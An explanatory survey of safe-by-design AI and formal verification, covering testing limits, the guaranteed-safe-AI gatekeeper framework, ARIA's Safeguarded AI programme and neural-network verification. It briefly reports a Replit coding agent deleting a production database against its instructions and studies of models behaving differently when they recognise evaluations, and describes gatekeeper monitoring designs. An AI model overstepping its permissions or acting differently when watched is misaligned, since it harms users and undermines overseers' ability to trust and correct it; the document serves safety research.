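# Safe-by-design AI systems and formal guarantees of reliability

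## What a formal guarantee is and why testing cannot replace it

Safe-by-design AI is a research field that tries to build AI systems in which certain failures cannot occur, or occur no more often than a stated rate, and to back that claim with mathematics. Its main tool is formal verification, which means proving, usually with software, that a system meets its specification in every case the proof covers. A specification is a precise statement of which behaviours or outcomes are acceptable. Computer scientists have verified ordinary programs in this way for decades, including whole operating-system kernels. Developers of advanced AI instead mostly train a model, test it, invite people to attack it, and repair the faults that turn up. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that gathered several of the mathematical approaches under one name,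 objects that testers can miss serious faults.

Capability is what a system can do at its best or on average. Reliability is how consistently it does what its task requires, across repeated runs, changed conditions and rare cases. A system can be highly capable and still unreliable. The software company Replit offers a coding assistant that is an AI agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, files or code. The assistant was good enough for people to let it work on live software, but it deleted a production database although its instructions forbade this. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite the case to show that an average success rate hides how serious each failure is, since a deleted database and a badly formatted reply each count as one failed task. They found that reliability had improved much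 less than accuracy over two years of new models. They also point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable working alone.

A system is safe by design when its builders intend its structure or training method to rule out a class of failures, rather than leaving people to find and correct them afterwards. In the Replit case, that could mean giving the assistant no permission to delete the production database, which would prevent the deletion even if the model ignored an instruction not to do it. "Safe by design" always refers to a particular class of failures, so an assistant that cannot delete the database can still write bad code.

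### The parts of a guarantee

A formal guarantee is a mathematical statement that a system meets a specification, given stated assumptions. It has four parts: the system, the assumptions about its environment, the specification, and the certificate.

For example, an insulin pump runs a program that chooses a dose every few minutes. That program is the system. The specification might be that the total dose in any two hours never exceeds a limit set by a doctor. The assumptions are that the clock keeps time and that the motor delivers the dose the program commands. The certificate is a proof that no sequence of sensor readings can make the program exceed the limit.

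That specification covers only the program's output. If the doctor also wants a guarantee that the patient's blood sugar will never fall to a dangerous level, the proof needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of the environment and of how the system's actions affect it. Here, the world model would describe how the body responds to insulin. Most of what people mean by safety concerns outcomes, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, one can verify relations between inputs and outputs, but not between inputs and outcomes.

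A certificate is an object, such as a proof or a special function, that is easy to check and whose validity implies the guarantee. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but according to Dalrymple and colleagues, a program of a few hundred lines can be enough to check one. People therefore do not need to understand the AI system or even the proof, as long as they understand the checker. The source of the proof does not matter either, so even an AI system that nobody trusts could write it.

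A verifier is a program that checks whether a system or a proposed action meets the specification. It is sound if it never approves something that violates the specification. A sound verifier can still reject things that meet the specification, and one that rejects everything is sound but useless. Many practical verifiers use cautious simplifications of the system to make the mathematics manageable, so they reject some safe systems.

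A guarantee's trusted base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. For the pump, this includes the doctor's limit, the clock, the motor, the processor and the proof checker. A valid proof does not protect against a fault in any of them. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs relied on but did not verify.

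Errors in the world model weaken a guarantee by an amount one can calculate. If a proof covers *n* steps and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the specification holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is one in a million, this assured probability is about 99.99% over a hundred steps but only about 37% over a million. Assumptions can also fail all at once. Zou (2026), in *What Today's “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, gives the example of a self-driving car that engineers validated for certain weather and sensor conditions. If visibility falls outside those conditions, the safety claim no longer holds, and the car has to detect this and work out what it can still do safely.

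### Every case, most cases, or eventually

Guarantees differ in strength, and the word "proved" can go with any of them.

A guarantee for every case covers all inputs or situations within its assumptions. The pump's dose limit is an example. A guarantee with a bounded probability of failure allows violations, but only with probability at most δ, which might be one in a million. That probability may come from chance events in the world, random choices inside the system, or random sampling of the data used to calculate the bound, and the reader has to check which.

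An asymptotic guarantee holds only with unlimited data or computing power. It typically shows that an estimate of risk approaches the true value, or that a search would eventually cover every input. When somebody has to decide whether to switch the system on, the estimate may still be far off. Dalrymple and colleagues accept asymptotic guarantees in their definition of guaranteed safe AI, but they place strong guarantees at level 8 and above on their 0-to-10 scale of verifiers. Level 8 requires a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite run. That threshold seems right, because without a rate of convergence an operator cannot know how long to wait.

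### How much testing it would take

If a system passes *n* independent trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. To derive this, let *p* be the probability of failure on each trial, so the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects not seen in a trial. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a given reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 500, which is why *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* cautions against reading "zero events detected" as proof of harmlessness.

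Safety-critical industries set targets far below 1 in 500. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on aircraft systems, *AC 25.1309-1B*, puts the acceptable probability of a catastrophic failure on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. If each hour counts as one trial, showing this rate by testing requires 3/*n* = 10⁻⁹, so *n* is three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

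In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. They put the expected wait for a single failure at over 1.1 million years on one test machine, and 114 years on 10,000 machines. They also considered whether engineers could fix bugs as they appeared and extrapolate the improvement. Using debugging records from six real programs, and generously assuming that the trend would continue, they estimated that finding just the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

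Testing does much better when the target is modest. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries and crashes are far more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to make the same comparison for them. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra (2016) noted that 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in six weeks. But a fleet of that size is already widespread deployment, and it would expose other road users to the risk being tested.

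AI software is easy to copy, so it can accumulate test hours quickly. A million copies running in parallel would log three billion hours in about four months. But somebody has to judge whether each output was correct. Butler and Finelli already noted this burden for flight software, and it grows when the output is a legal memo or a plan. A new version of the model also needs its own evidence, since a clean record for the old one does not carry over automatically. The trials must also resemble real use.

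This last condition is the hardest to meet. Human drivers may learn to drive more aggressively around self-driving cars, and the test miles would then no longer represent the traffic those cars face. Attackers also choose their inputs deliberately rather than at random. Evaluators examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day.

An AI system may respond to being tested. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test. In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, an AI judge linked this awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports this figure from Anthropic's own documentation and complains that the company gives little idea of which way the awareness pushed the model's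 behaviour.

Other evidence on the direction is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick, admittedly tentative experiment that added one line to a task designed to tempt models into cheating, saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's barely changed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, found a gap in the other direction. All six models studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured, correctly or incorrectly, changed the results substantially.

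Tests can make a model look more or less reliable than it is, so it is unclear what margin to subtract from the results. The 3/*n* bound describes behaviour in tests only, and more trials of the same sort do not change that. A proof that covers every input avoids this problem because it applies to inputs that look like tests and to those that do not.

### Why neural networks are hard to verify

For complex systems, where exhaustive tests are impossible or impractical, the FAA instead accepts a disciplined development process in which engineers write down the requirements, check that these are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. Engineers also assume that any single component will fail and design the aircraft to survive that failure. Checking against requirements is possible because conventional software has a written design. A proof about such software can follow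 the design, showing, for example, that one loop keeps a quantity within bounds and that the next step relies only on those bounds.

A neural network has no such design. It consists of many numbers, often billions, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit the data. No engineer chose the individual numbers or can say what each is for, so a reviewer has little to compare with the requirements, and a proof has no ready-made intermediate steps.

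There are also too many possible inputs to list. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ different values. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, the number is 10⁵⁰⁰⁰. The number of inputs alone does not rule out a proof. Mathematicians routinely prove statements about infinitely many numbers by exploiting regularity, but the function that a trained network computes has much less regularity than a formula written by a person.

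The specification is also hard to write. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person who follows it and the world they live in, so the formula would need a very detailed world model. The specification could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but that requires a dependable way to read beliefs out of a network. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases. A measurable stand-in, such as the number of complaints, is subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A system that optimises hard for fewer complaints will tend to find harmful advice that draws few complaints.

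Engineers can sometimes avoid this difficulty by specifying the behavior of the whole machine. Nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, but engineers can express "the car does not hit anything" in terms of positions and speeds. Proving it remains hard, because the proof must account for a vision network that has no specification of its own.

### Four levels of maturity

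Published guarantees range from sketches to working products. Four maturity levels sort them by the evidence behind them:

- Argued on paper: there is a theorem or a reasoned proposal, but no working system that carries the guarantee.
- Shown on small examples: researchers have built the system and checked the guarantee, on a toy problem, a small network or a simplified simulation.
- Shown on a realistic system: the guarantee covers a system of the size and complexity that people would want to use, and somebody has compared its assumptions with real conditions.
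- In routine use: people outside the research team depend on the system in ordinary operation, and the guarantee applies to the version they run.

The level applies to a guarantee for a particular use. A popular product does not reach the top level if its makers proved their theorem only for a small-scale version of it, and the same technique can be at different levels in different fields. For example, engineers routinely write safety specifications for automatic controllers, but Dalrymple and colleagues could cite only theoretical proposals for a general definition of harm that could govern a chatbot.

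## Guaranteed safe AI: checking actions against a formal model of the world

A proof about outcomes needs a world model and a specification, which advanced AI systems usually lack. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to supply both. They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" when it has a quantitative safety guarantee made up of a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Dalrymple's coauthors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

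The definition leaves open how developers build the AI system itself, but its requirements for the other parts are demanding. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and where the modellers simplify, they should include too many possibilities rather than too few. The specification has to set an acceptable level of risk, which the authors would ideally leave to public deliberation.

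### Grading the three components

The paper grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The grades do not reflect feasibility, so the components with the highest grades may never be built.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges go by intuition | Improvised tests |
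| 2 | A learned generator of cause-and-effect models, which people test against models that scientists wrote | Rules in ordinary language, which an opaque AI system interprets | A standard set of tests, so that outsiders can compare systems |
| 3 | Cause-and-effect models, perhaps AI-written, that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | Random tests generated from templates |
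| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Formal logic at the top, with neural networks deciding when a human concept applies | Automated search for inputs that cause failures, using only the system's outputs |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Formal rules that AI writes in pieces and people audit piece by piece | The same search, also using the system's internal states |
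| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for broad safety properties | A method that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Eventual full coverage, with the search aimed at likely failures first |
| 8 | | | The same, plus a formula for what remains uncovered after a finite run |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
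| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

The three scales are independent, and one system can mix levels. For example, engineers might prove a property of a sensor that holds in every possible world but still rely on a much weaker model of how the public behaves. The insulin pump's dose limit comes close to level 5 in the first column because it holds however the patient's body responds.

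Engineers can write the world model by hand for well-understood machines such as aircraft controllers. For anything much more complicated, Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to do most of the modeling. A language model could write the world model as a probabilistic program, which is code that includes chance events, and experts could then read and correct it. The main doubt is whether such a program would predict accurately enough. AI could also learn many candidate theories from data and weight each by how well it explains the evidence. In a new situation, a single learned model can give high probability to a wrong prediction, but several theories may give different predictions, which the verifier can treat as a warning. Bengio's own design, Scientist AI, starts from this idea.

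When nobody can defend any particular probability, a situation known as Knightian uncertainty, the world model lists a range of possibilities, and the proof has to hold for all of them. One proposal is to model human behaviour this way. A model that predicted human behaviour accurately would be about as complex as a human-level AI system, and nobody could audit it, but a list of things that people might do can stay readable. The drawback is that the verifier will be cautious, rejecting an action if any behaviour on the list would make it unsafe.

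A specification also differs from the reward that many AI systems learn to maximise. If a reward can always go higher, the system always has a reason to keep trying to increase it. Guaranteed safe AI therefore requires a specification that a system can satisfy completely, after which it gains nothing from further effort.

### One action through the gatekeeper

Suppose an AI system helps run a regional power grid. The grid and all the figures in this example are invented. At 17:30 the system proposes to shut down a gas plant for half an hour and import cheaper power over two long-distance lines. The command must first go through a gatekeeper, a component that lets an action through only if it passes a safety check.

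The specification limits the probability of a blackout during the half hour to at most 1 in 100,000, or 10⁻⁵. The world model describes how much each line can carry, how power shifts to the other line when one fails, and how fast the plants can start. It assigns probabilities to line failures and demand, but gives only a range for the wind farms' output, between 600 and 900 megawatts.

According to the model, this plan causes a blackout only if one line fails and demand is too high for the other line to carry alone. The probability that a line fails within the half hour is at most 2 × 10⁻⁵. If that happens and the wind is at its worst, the probability that demand is too high is at most 0.8. Multiplying the two gives an upper bound of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ on the probability of a blackout, which is above the limit, so the gatekeeper rejects the plan.

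The AI system then proposes the same import with a large battery held in reserve. Demand now has to be much higher to cause a blackout, and the probability of demand that high is at most 0.2. The new bound is 4 × 10⁻⁶.

The operator also has to allow for errors in the model. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most one in ten million each minute, half an hour adds about 3 × 10⁻⁶. The total is then 7 × 10⁻⁶, and the gatekeeper approves the plan. If the probability is one in a million each minute, model error alone adds 3 × 10⁻⁵, and no half-hour plan could pass. The decision can therefore depend more on the operator's estimate of model error than on the proof.

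Approval lasts until 18:00, when the AI system needs a new one. A short horizon makes the proof easier and gives model errors less time to accumulate. A monitor compares the wind farms' output with the range in the model. If the output drops to 550 megawatts, the proof no longer applies, and the monitor hands control to a simpler backup system. Dalrymple and colleagues stress that switching the AI off is often not enough, since a grid or a moving car still needs something to control it.

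A fixed limit also causes trouble when doing nothing is dangerous. If a storm had already raised the risk of a blackout to 1 in 10,000, this gatekeeper would reject a plan that cut it to 1 in 50,000. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann's plan for a British research programme that she directs, gives an example of a specification that would avoid this by limiting the probability of harm relative to doing nothing.

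The gatekeeper is a program, so an attacker who controls the computer it runs on can ignore every proof. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who later co-wrote the 2024 paper, addressed this problem in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). As Dalrymple and colleagues summarise it, that proposal starts with simple sensors, memory devices and processors, each with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification and a protocol that reveals any tampering. Engineers then combine these parts into larger systems and use the parts' proofs to verify each system. The suggested products include DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area or after a set time.

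### The gap between the model and the world

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the dangers are in the physical world. His main example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers used a tool called PropCheck to prove that bugs in the lander's own software would not make it fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to an analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk. Dickson adds that nobody sells a drone or a self-driving car with a proof that it will not crash, although such a proof would be worth a lot of money.

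Dickson assumes that his opponents are promising a failure rate of zero, but the 2024 definition requires only a bound on the probability of failure. Its authors also reply that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world, and that a formal model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so other people can dispute them.

But writing an assumption down does not show how often it fails, so even when formal verification removes the need for endless tests of the controller, the model still has to be tested. The grid operator needed a model that is wrong at most once in ten million minutes. By the 3/*n* rule, confirming this at 95% confidence would take 30 million error-free minutes, or about 57 years. Old grid records can supply many of those minutes, but only for conditions that have already occurred.

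Omohundro answered Dickson in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing that physicists already have complete laws for everything in ordinary experience and that engineers connect their working models to those laws. Another commenter disputed that connection, writing that in practice engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, fill the gaps with measurements, and overbuild so that the effects they cannot model don't matter. This objection seems right, and it makes a level 4 world model look very distant for most machines.

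Engineers can still do a lot with less than level 4. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, according to figures that Dalrymple and colleagues cite, while later bridges, designed with better theory, fail at a rate below 0.4% per decade. That theory gives estimates, and engineers add safety margins to them. A gatekeeper with an audited but imperfect model would be useful in a similar way, but it would provide less assurance than the word "guaranteed" suggests.

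Omohundro's better argument is that engineers can choose to build machines whose safety they can prove, so nobody has to verify arbitrary machines. The operator in the example could keep a larger battery reserve, so that rough knowledge of demand would be enough.

Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a proof describes the machine they are using. A buyer would have to compare the circuits with the design, and someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine at all. He concludes that such guarantees would need continuous physical inspection. Tegmark and Omohundro's tamper-proof hardware is meant to solve this problem, but Ammann still lists the problem as open in 2026.

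### Writing down what counts as harm

A specification for the power grid is easy to write because everyone agrees on what a blackout is. Dickson gives misinformation as an example of something harder to specify. A genuine photograph can mislead people when somebody posts it out of context, and a developer cannot know whether a chatbot's reply will end up in a private email or a political speech.

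A commenter on Dickson's essay showed that the problem arises even between computers. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. But a database server elsewhere on the internet might have an undiscovered bug that a series of ordinary requests would trigger. To prove that the program never sends such a series, the programmer would need a description of every system the program might ever contact, including its unknown bugs.

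Dalrymple and colleagues offer several partial solutions. One is to learn the specification from people's choices, but they concede that even unlimited data usually fit several sets of preferences. Another is to impose a stricter rule than necessary, such as giving the AI system no incentive to influence the outside world, but this excludes most useful work. More promisingly, AI systems could draft specifications and look for cases where two drafts conflict, so that people can decide those cases one at a time. Still, people would have to notice a kind of harm before they could forbid it, and none of these methods ensures that they will.

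When asked whether he really hoped to prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, Omohundro replied that he was focused on protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI. This goal is much easier to specify, because an engineer can state what one system must never do, such as leak its cryptographic keys, without listing everything an AI might do elsewhere. But it also guarantees less. The questioner pointed out that a hostile AI could set up its own equipment in a hidden place, outside any verified infrastructure, and Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem.

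### Biology and society

One application in the 2024 paper is an AI "bioengineering agent" that would verify, for any given DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set bound. Dickson considers how much simulation this would require. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus can take years to do its damage. The simulation would also need data on the body's initial state. Google scientists' map of one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. The speaker of *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes the same complaint and compares the request to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

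A commenter called this objection a straw man, because the same paper also proposes a synthesiser that cannot make certain listed pathogens, and checking an order against a list needs no model of the human body. The commenter is right about the synthesiser, but the paper also includes the bioengineering agent, and Dickson's objection to that agent stands. Biologists can build the list now, but it would not protect against a pathogen that nobody has thought of, which is one of the dangers people fear from advanced AI.

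More generally, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible if AI can predict the world well enough to carry out complicated plans with high reliability, as it does in the most worrying scenarios. But the existence of such a system would not show that a verifier's model is possible. The system needs to predict only the consequences of one plan, and it can choose a plan whose consequences are easy to predict. A verifier needs a model that covers every action it might approve and that people can audit.

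AI might build the missing models. Dickson doubted that this would happen before AI far surpassed human experts, because he thought AI would help with proofs much more than with modelling. Omohundro reported that specialists expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a PhD mathematician by 2026, and AI has since passed that level. This makes verification easier, but it is still unclear whether AI can produce a model of the immune system, or of an election, that experts would accept as complete.

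### Who would pay for the checks

Verification takes money and time, and it also rules out some good actions. In the grid example, the verifier assumed the worst about the wind, so the first plan it rejected may well have been safe. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* likes the idea of using AI to write verified software but thinks that anyone who does only this, instead of building generally capable AI, will lose to competitors.

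Dalrymple and colleagues expect reuse to reduce the work required. Developers have to repeat their tests for each new model, but they can reuse a good specification and a working verifier across models. This works well for a power grid, whose safety rules may outlast many controllers, but poorly for a general assistant, which would need a new world model for each new kind of task.

A law could remove the competitive advantage of skipping the checks. In *Provably Safe AI*, another FAR.AI talk, Tegmark proposes banning artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, much as governments ban the sale of medicines without them. Competitors abroad could still skip the checks unless their governments agreed to a similar ban. Dalrymple and colleagues hope certificates would help, since rival countries could check each other's proofs without much trust, as they already check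 compliance with nuclear treaties. But each country would need to be sure that the other's proof matches the system it actually runs, so this approach depends on solving Dickson's problem, which remains open.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research. Dalrymple designed the programme and was its first director. According to an early version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, its goal was to develop the safety standards needed for "transformational AI".

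ARIA (2024) divided the work into three technical areas and opened the first call for proposals with £3.5 million. Mathematicians and programmers would create languages and tools for world models, specifications and proofs. A machine-learning team would train AI systems to use them. Application teams would then use the resulting gatekeeper in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. According to Ammann, the programme also had a political purpose. Successful demonstrations were supposed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

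ARIA had set aside £18 million for the machine-learning team, which was to be a single non-profit organisation. It paid up to five groups to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, but cancelled the competition in November 2025, shortly before the deadline. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that each new commercial model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary models would soon learn most of the necessary skills without a dedicated team, and that he would probably have rejected every proposal. When he told colleagues this, the agency's chief technology officer suggested stopping the competition immediately.

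A few months later ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of applications to physical systems. These were supposed to demonstrate a safer alternative to the general-purpose chat interface, on the assumption that companies might not make high-risk AI, useful for both civilian and military purposes, openly available. ARIA explains on its main *Safeguarded AI* page that it dropped the phase because progress had falsified this assumption. This reason is more troubling for the original idea, because a safer interface protects people only if it replaces the dangerous one, which companies were already selling by then.

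Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann, another author of the 2024 paper, took over as director. In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by having AI produce software and designs that come with proofs. It is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA based its decision on the speed of AI progress and the behaviour of companies and governments. It has not reported that a gatekeeper failed a technical test. But the decision supports the objection about competition, since even the programme's leaders no longer expect the world to adopt gatekeepers in time.

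### What the new toolkit should do

The £18 million went to the toolkit, whose most basic part is a common mathematical language. A power grid has voltages that change smoothly and switches that are either on or off. It is also affected by weather that nobody can predict exactly, and a neural network may control it. Engineers model these with different kinds of mathematics, so it is hard to combine the results into one proof about the whole grid. Ammann wants a language that can express all of them and show how they fit together. It should handle infinite and continuous sets of states, and uncertainty both with and without probabilities. It relies on category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how structures combine. She compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind most of today's databases.

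The result should be a single definition of the language, about as long as a dissertation. ARIA lists 22 theory teams among its *Safeguarded AI* projects and marks seven of them as closed. The 22 teams include universities and independent researchers, and their topics range from neural-network verification to philosophy.

The next part is a database for many AI agents to share. Existing proof software stores its work as text files for human readers. The database would instead store models, specifications and proofs as structured objects, so that an agent could find and change one part without reading the rest. It would accept a theorem only after checking the proof, so every theorem in it would be true if the checker and the axioms are sound. Agents could work on their own copies at the same time and merge the results. If two changes conflicted, the database would identify the rule they broke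 in combination. It would also store certificates such as Lyapunov functions, which can prove that a controlled system stays stable.

If AI writes the proofs and a small program checks them, most of the remaining risk lies in the specification and the assumptions, the same weak points that Dickson identified. The toolkit therefore needs an interface that helps people audit both, for example by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions. This may make bad assumptions easier to find, but people will still have to recognise them as bad. Another group works on social questions, such as how people with different attitudes to risk can agree on a limit, and how a company can prove something about its system without revealing private information.

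### What the application teams delivered

The first-phase application teams kept their funding until their projects ended. The clearest published result comes from SAILS, a project on pharmaceutical supply chains led by the start-up HASH. ARIA reports that the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes, identified the most promising uses, and is now working with companies to build and test products. This work is useful preparation and includes part of a world model, but the report does not describe an AI system whose actions pass through a gatekeeper in a working supply chain.

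Two of the other projects were at Oxford. In one, computer scientists planned to use PRISM, an established program for calculating the probabilities of events in a formal model, to check AI tools for managing business processes. The University of Oxford's announcement, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), describes this plan but reports no results.

### The move to cybersecurity

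In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million for verified security software. The call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), sought three to six "Blue Teams" to build components whose main security properties have machine-checked proofs, with about £2.5–3.5 million for each team. Dalrymple had earlier suggested a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now use the internet for much of the communication that dedicated wires used to carry.

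Each team works in eight-week cycles. It spends six weeks building and verifying a component, then an independent "Red Team", which has watched the whole process, spends a week trying to break in. The final week is for studying the report and choosing the next target. ARIA included the Red Team because the specification may be incomplete, the proof may rest on an assumption that fails in use, or the team may have overlooked a way in. If the Red Team breaks a verified component, the teams will learn which of these went wrong, and such evidence has been scarce in the debate.

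The gap between model and world is much smaller in cybersecurity, because a program's possible behaviours are limited and engineers can describe them far more exactly than they can describe a virus or an election. But ARIA's claim covers only attacks that work purely by sending data to a machine, which excludes phishing, wrongly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical leaks from hardware. ARIA cites estimates that the attacks it covers account for 30–40% of the cost of cybercrime. The programme has moved to a use of verification that its critic, Dickson, never disputed and had recommended expanding for the software that runs power plants and water systems.

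The call closed on 1 July 2026, and ARIA planned to tell the winners by the end of July and start work on 1 September. As of 3 December, ARIA had named no winners on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, saying only that an announcement would follow "in the coming months". ARIA is still accepting proposals from more Blue Teams, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice gave 31 October as the next cut-off.

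ARIA has tried the mathematical languages, the tools and some early modelling of real industries from its original plan. It cancelled the machine-learning strand before choosing a team, so it never found out whether a specially trained AI system could write world models that experts trust. It also dropped the physical applications before any of those projects had reported a gatekeeper in operation. For an advanced AI system that acts in the physical world, the complete design of world model, specification, verifier and backup has therefore still only been argued for on paper, which is the lowest maturity level.

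## Proving properties of a trained neural network

Researchers can already prove some properties of neural networks without using a world model. They choose a set of possible inputs and prove that a trained network's output stays within a limit for every input in that set. As with the insulin pump's dose limit, the proof covers the network's output but not what happens in the world afterwards.

Researchers most often prove local robustness. For an image classifier, this means that the predicted class stays the same for every image made by changing each pixel of a given photograph by at most a small amount ε. A verifier either proves the property, finds a counterexample (an image within these limits that the network classifies differently), or runs out of time without an answer.

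### Bounding a small network

Many networks alternate between linear steps, which multiply numbers by fixed weights and add them up, and ReLU steps, which replace each negative number with zero and leave the others unchanged. For example, a tiny network might take one input *x* between −1 and 1 and output *y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). Suppose we want to prove that *y* ≤ 1. This is true because *y* is the absolute value of *x*, but a verifier has to establish it from the network's steps.

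The method that needs the least computation tracks an interval for each quantity. Both *x* and −*x* lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1, and their sum, *y*, lies between 0 and 2. The bound *y* ≤ 2 is correct but too loose to prove the claim. *y* could equal 2 only if *x* were 1 and −1 at once, but interval arithmetic does not record that both terms depend on the same *x*. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that methods of this kind "can make stupid mistakes" but says they work well in practice.

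Linear relaxation keeps track of the shared input by bounding each ReLU above and below with straight lines. If a ReLU's input *z* ranges from a negative number *l* to a positive number *u*, its output is at most *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*), the line joining the endpoints of its graph. In the example, ReLU(*x*) ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 and ReLU(−*x*) ≤ (1 − *x*)/2. These upper bounds sum to 1 for every *x*, which proves the claim.

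In a deeper network, the tool starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each ReLU with a line until only a linear expression in the inputs remains. Finding the maximum of that expression over a box of inputs is easy. The tool needs to approximate only "unstable" ReLUs, whose input can be either negative or positive, because a ReLU whose input keeps the same sign throughout the region is already linear there.

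When a ReLU enters the output with a minus sign, the tool needs a line below the ReLU instead. Any line α*z* with α between 0 and 1 works. Suppose the output is *x* + 1 − 2ReLU(*x*), whose true maximum is also 1. Choosing α = 0 gives the upper bound *x* + 1, and α = 1 gives 1 − *x*. Both can reach 2, but α = ½ gives exactly 1. Good tools search for the best slope for every unstable ReLU.

If the lines are still too loose, the tool can split the problem into parts, a method called branch and bound. In the original example, it can split at *x* = 0. For *x* between 0 and 1, the second ReLU is zero and *y* = *x*, so *y* ≤ 1. For *x* between −1 and 0, the first ReLU is zero and *y* = −*x*, so again *y* ≤ 1. The two halves cover every input, which proves the claim. On larger problems, the tool keeps splitting any part it cannot yet prove, either by dividing an input's range or by treating the two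 cases of an unstable ReLU separately. With unlimited time and exact arithmetic, this method can settle any such question about a ReLU network.

### From Reluplex to CROWN

Early verifiers translated the network into logical formulas and gave them to a general-purpose solver, which had to consider two cases for every ReLU. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that handles ReLUs directly and delays splitting them into cases for as long as possible. It could analyse networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could.

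Its test case was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The prototype consists of 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Each network takes five inputs describing the positions and speeds of the aircraft and scores five possible instructions. Because the inputs are few and physically meaningful, one property can cover a wide range of real encounters. The first verification runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 standard questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

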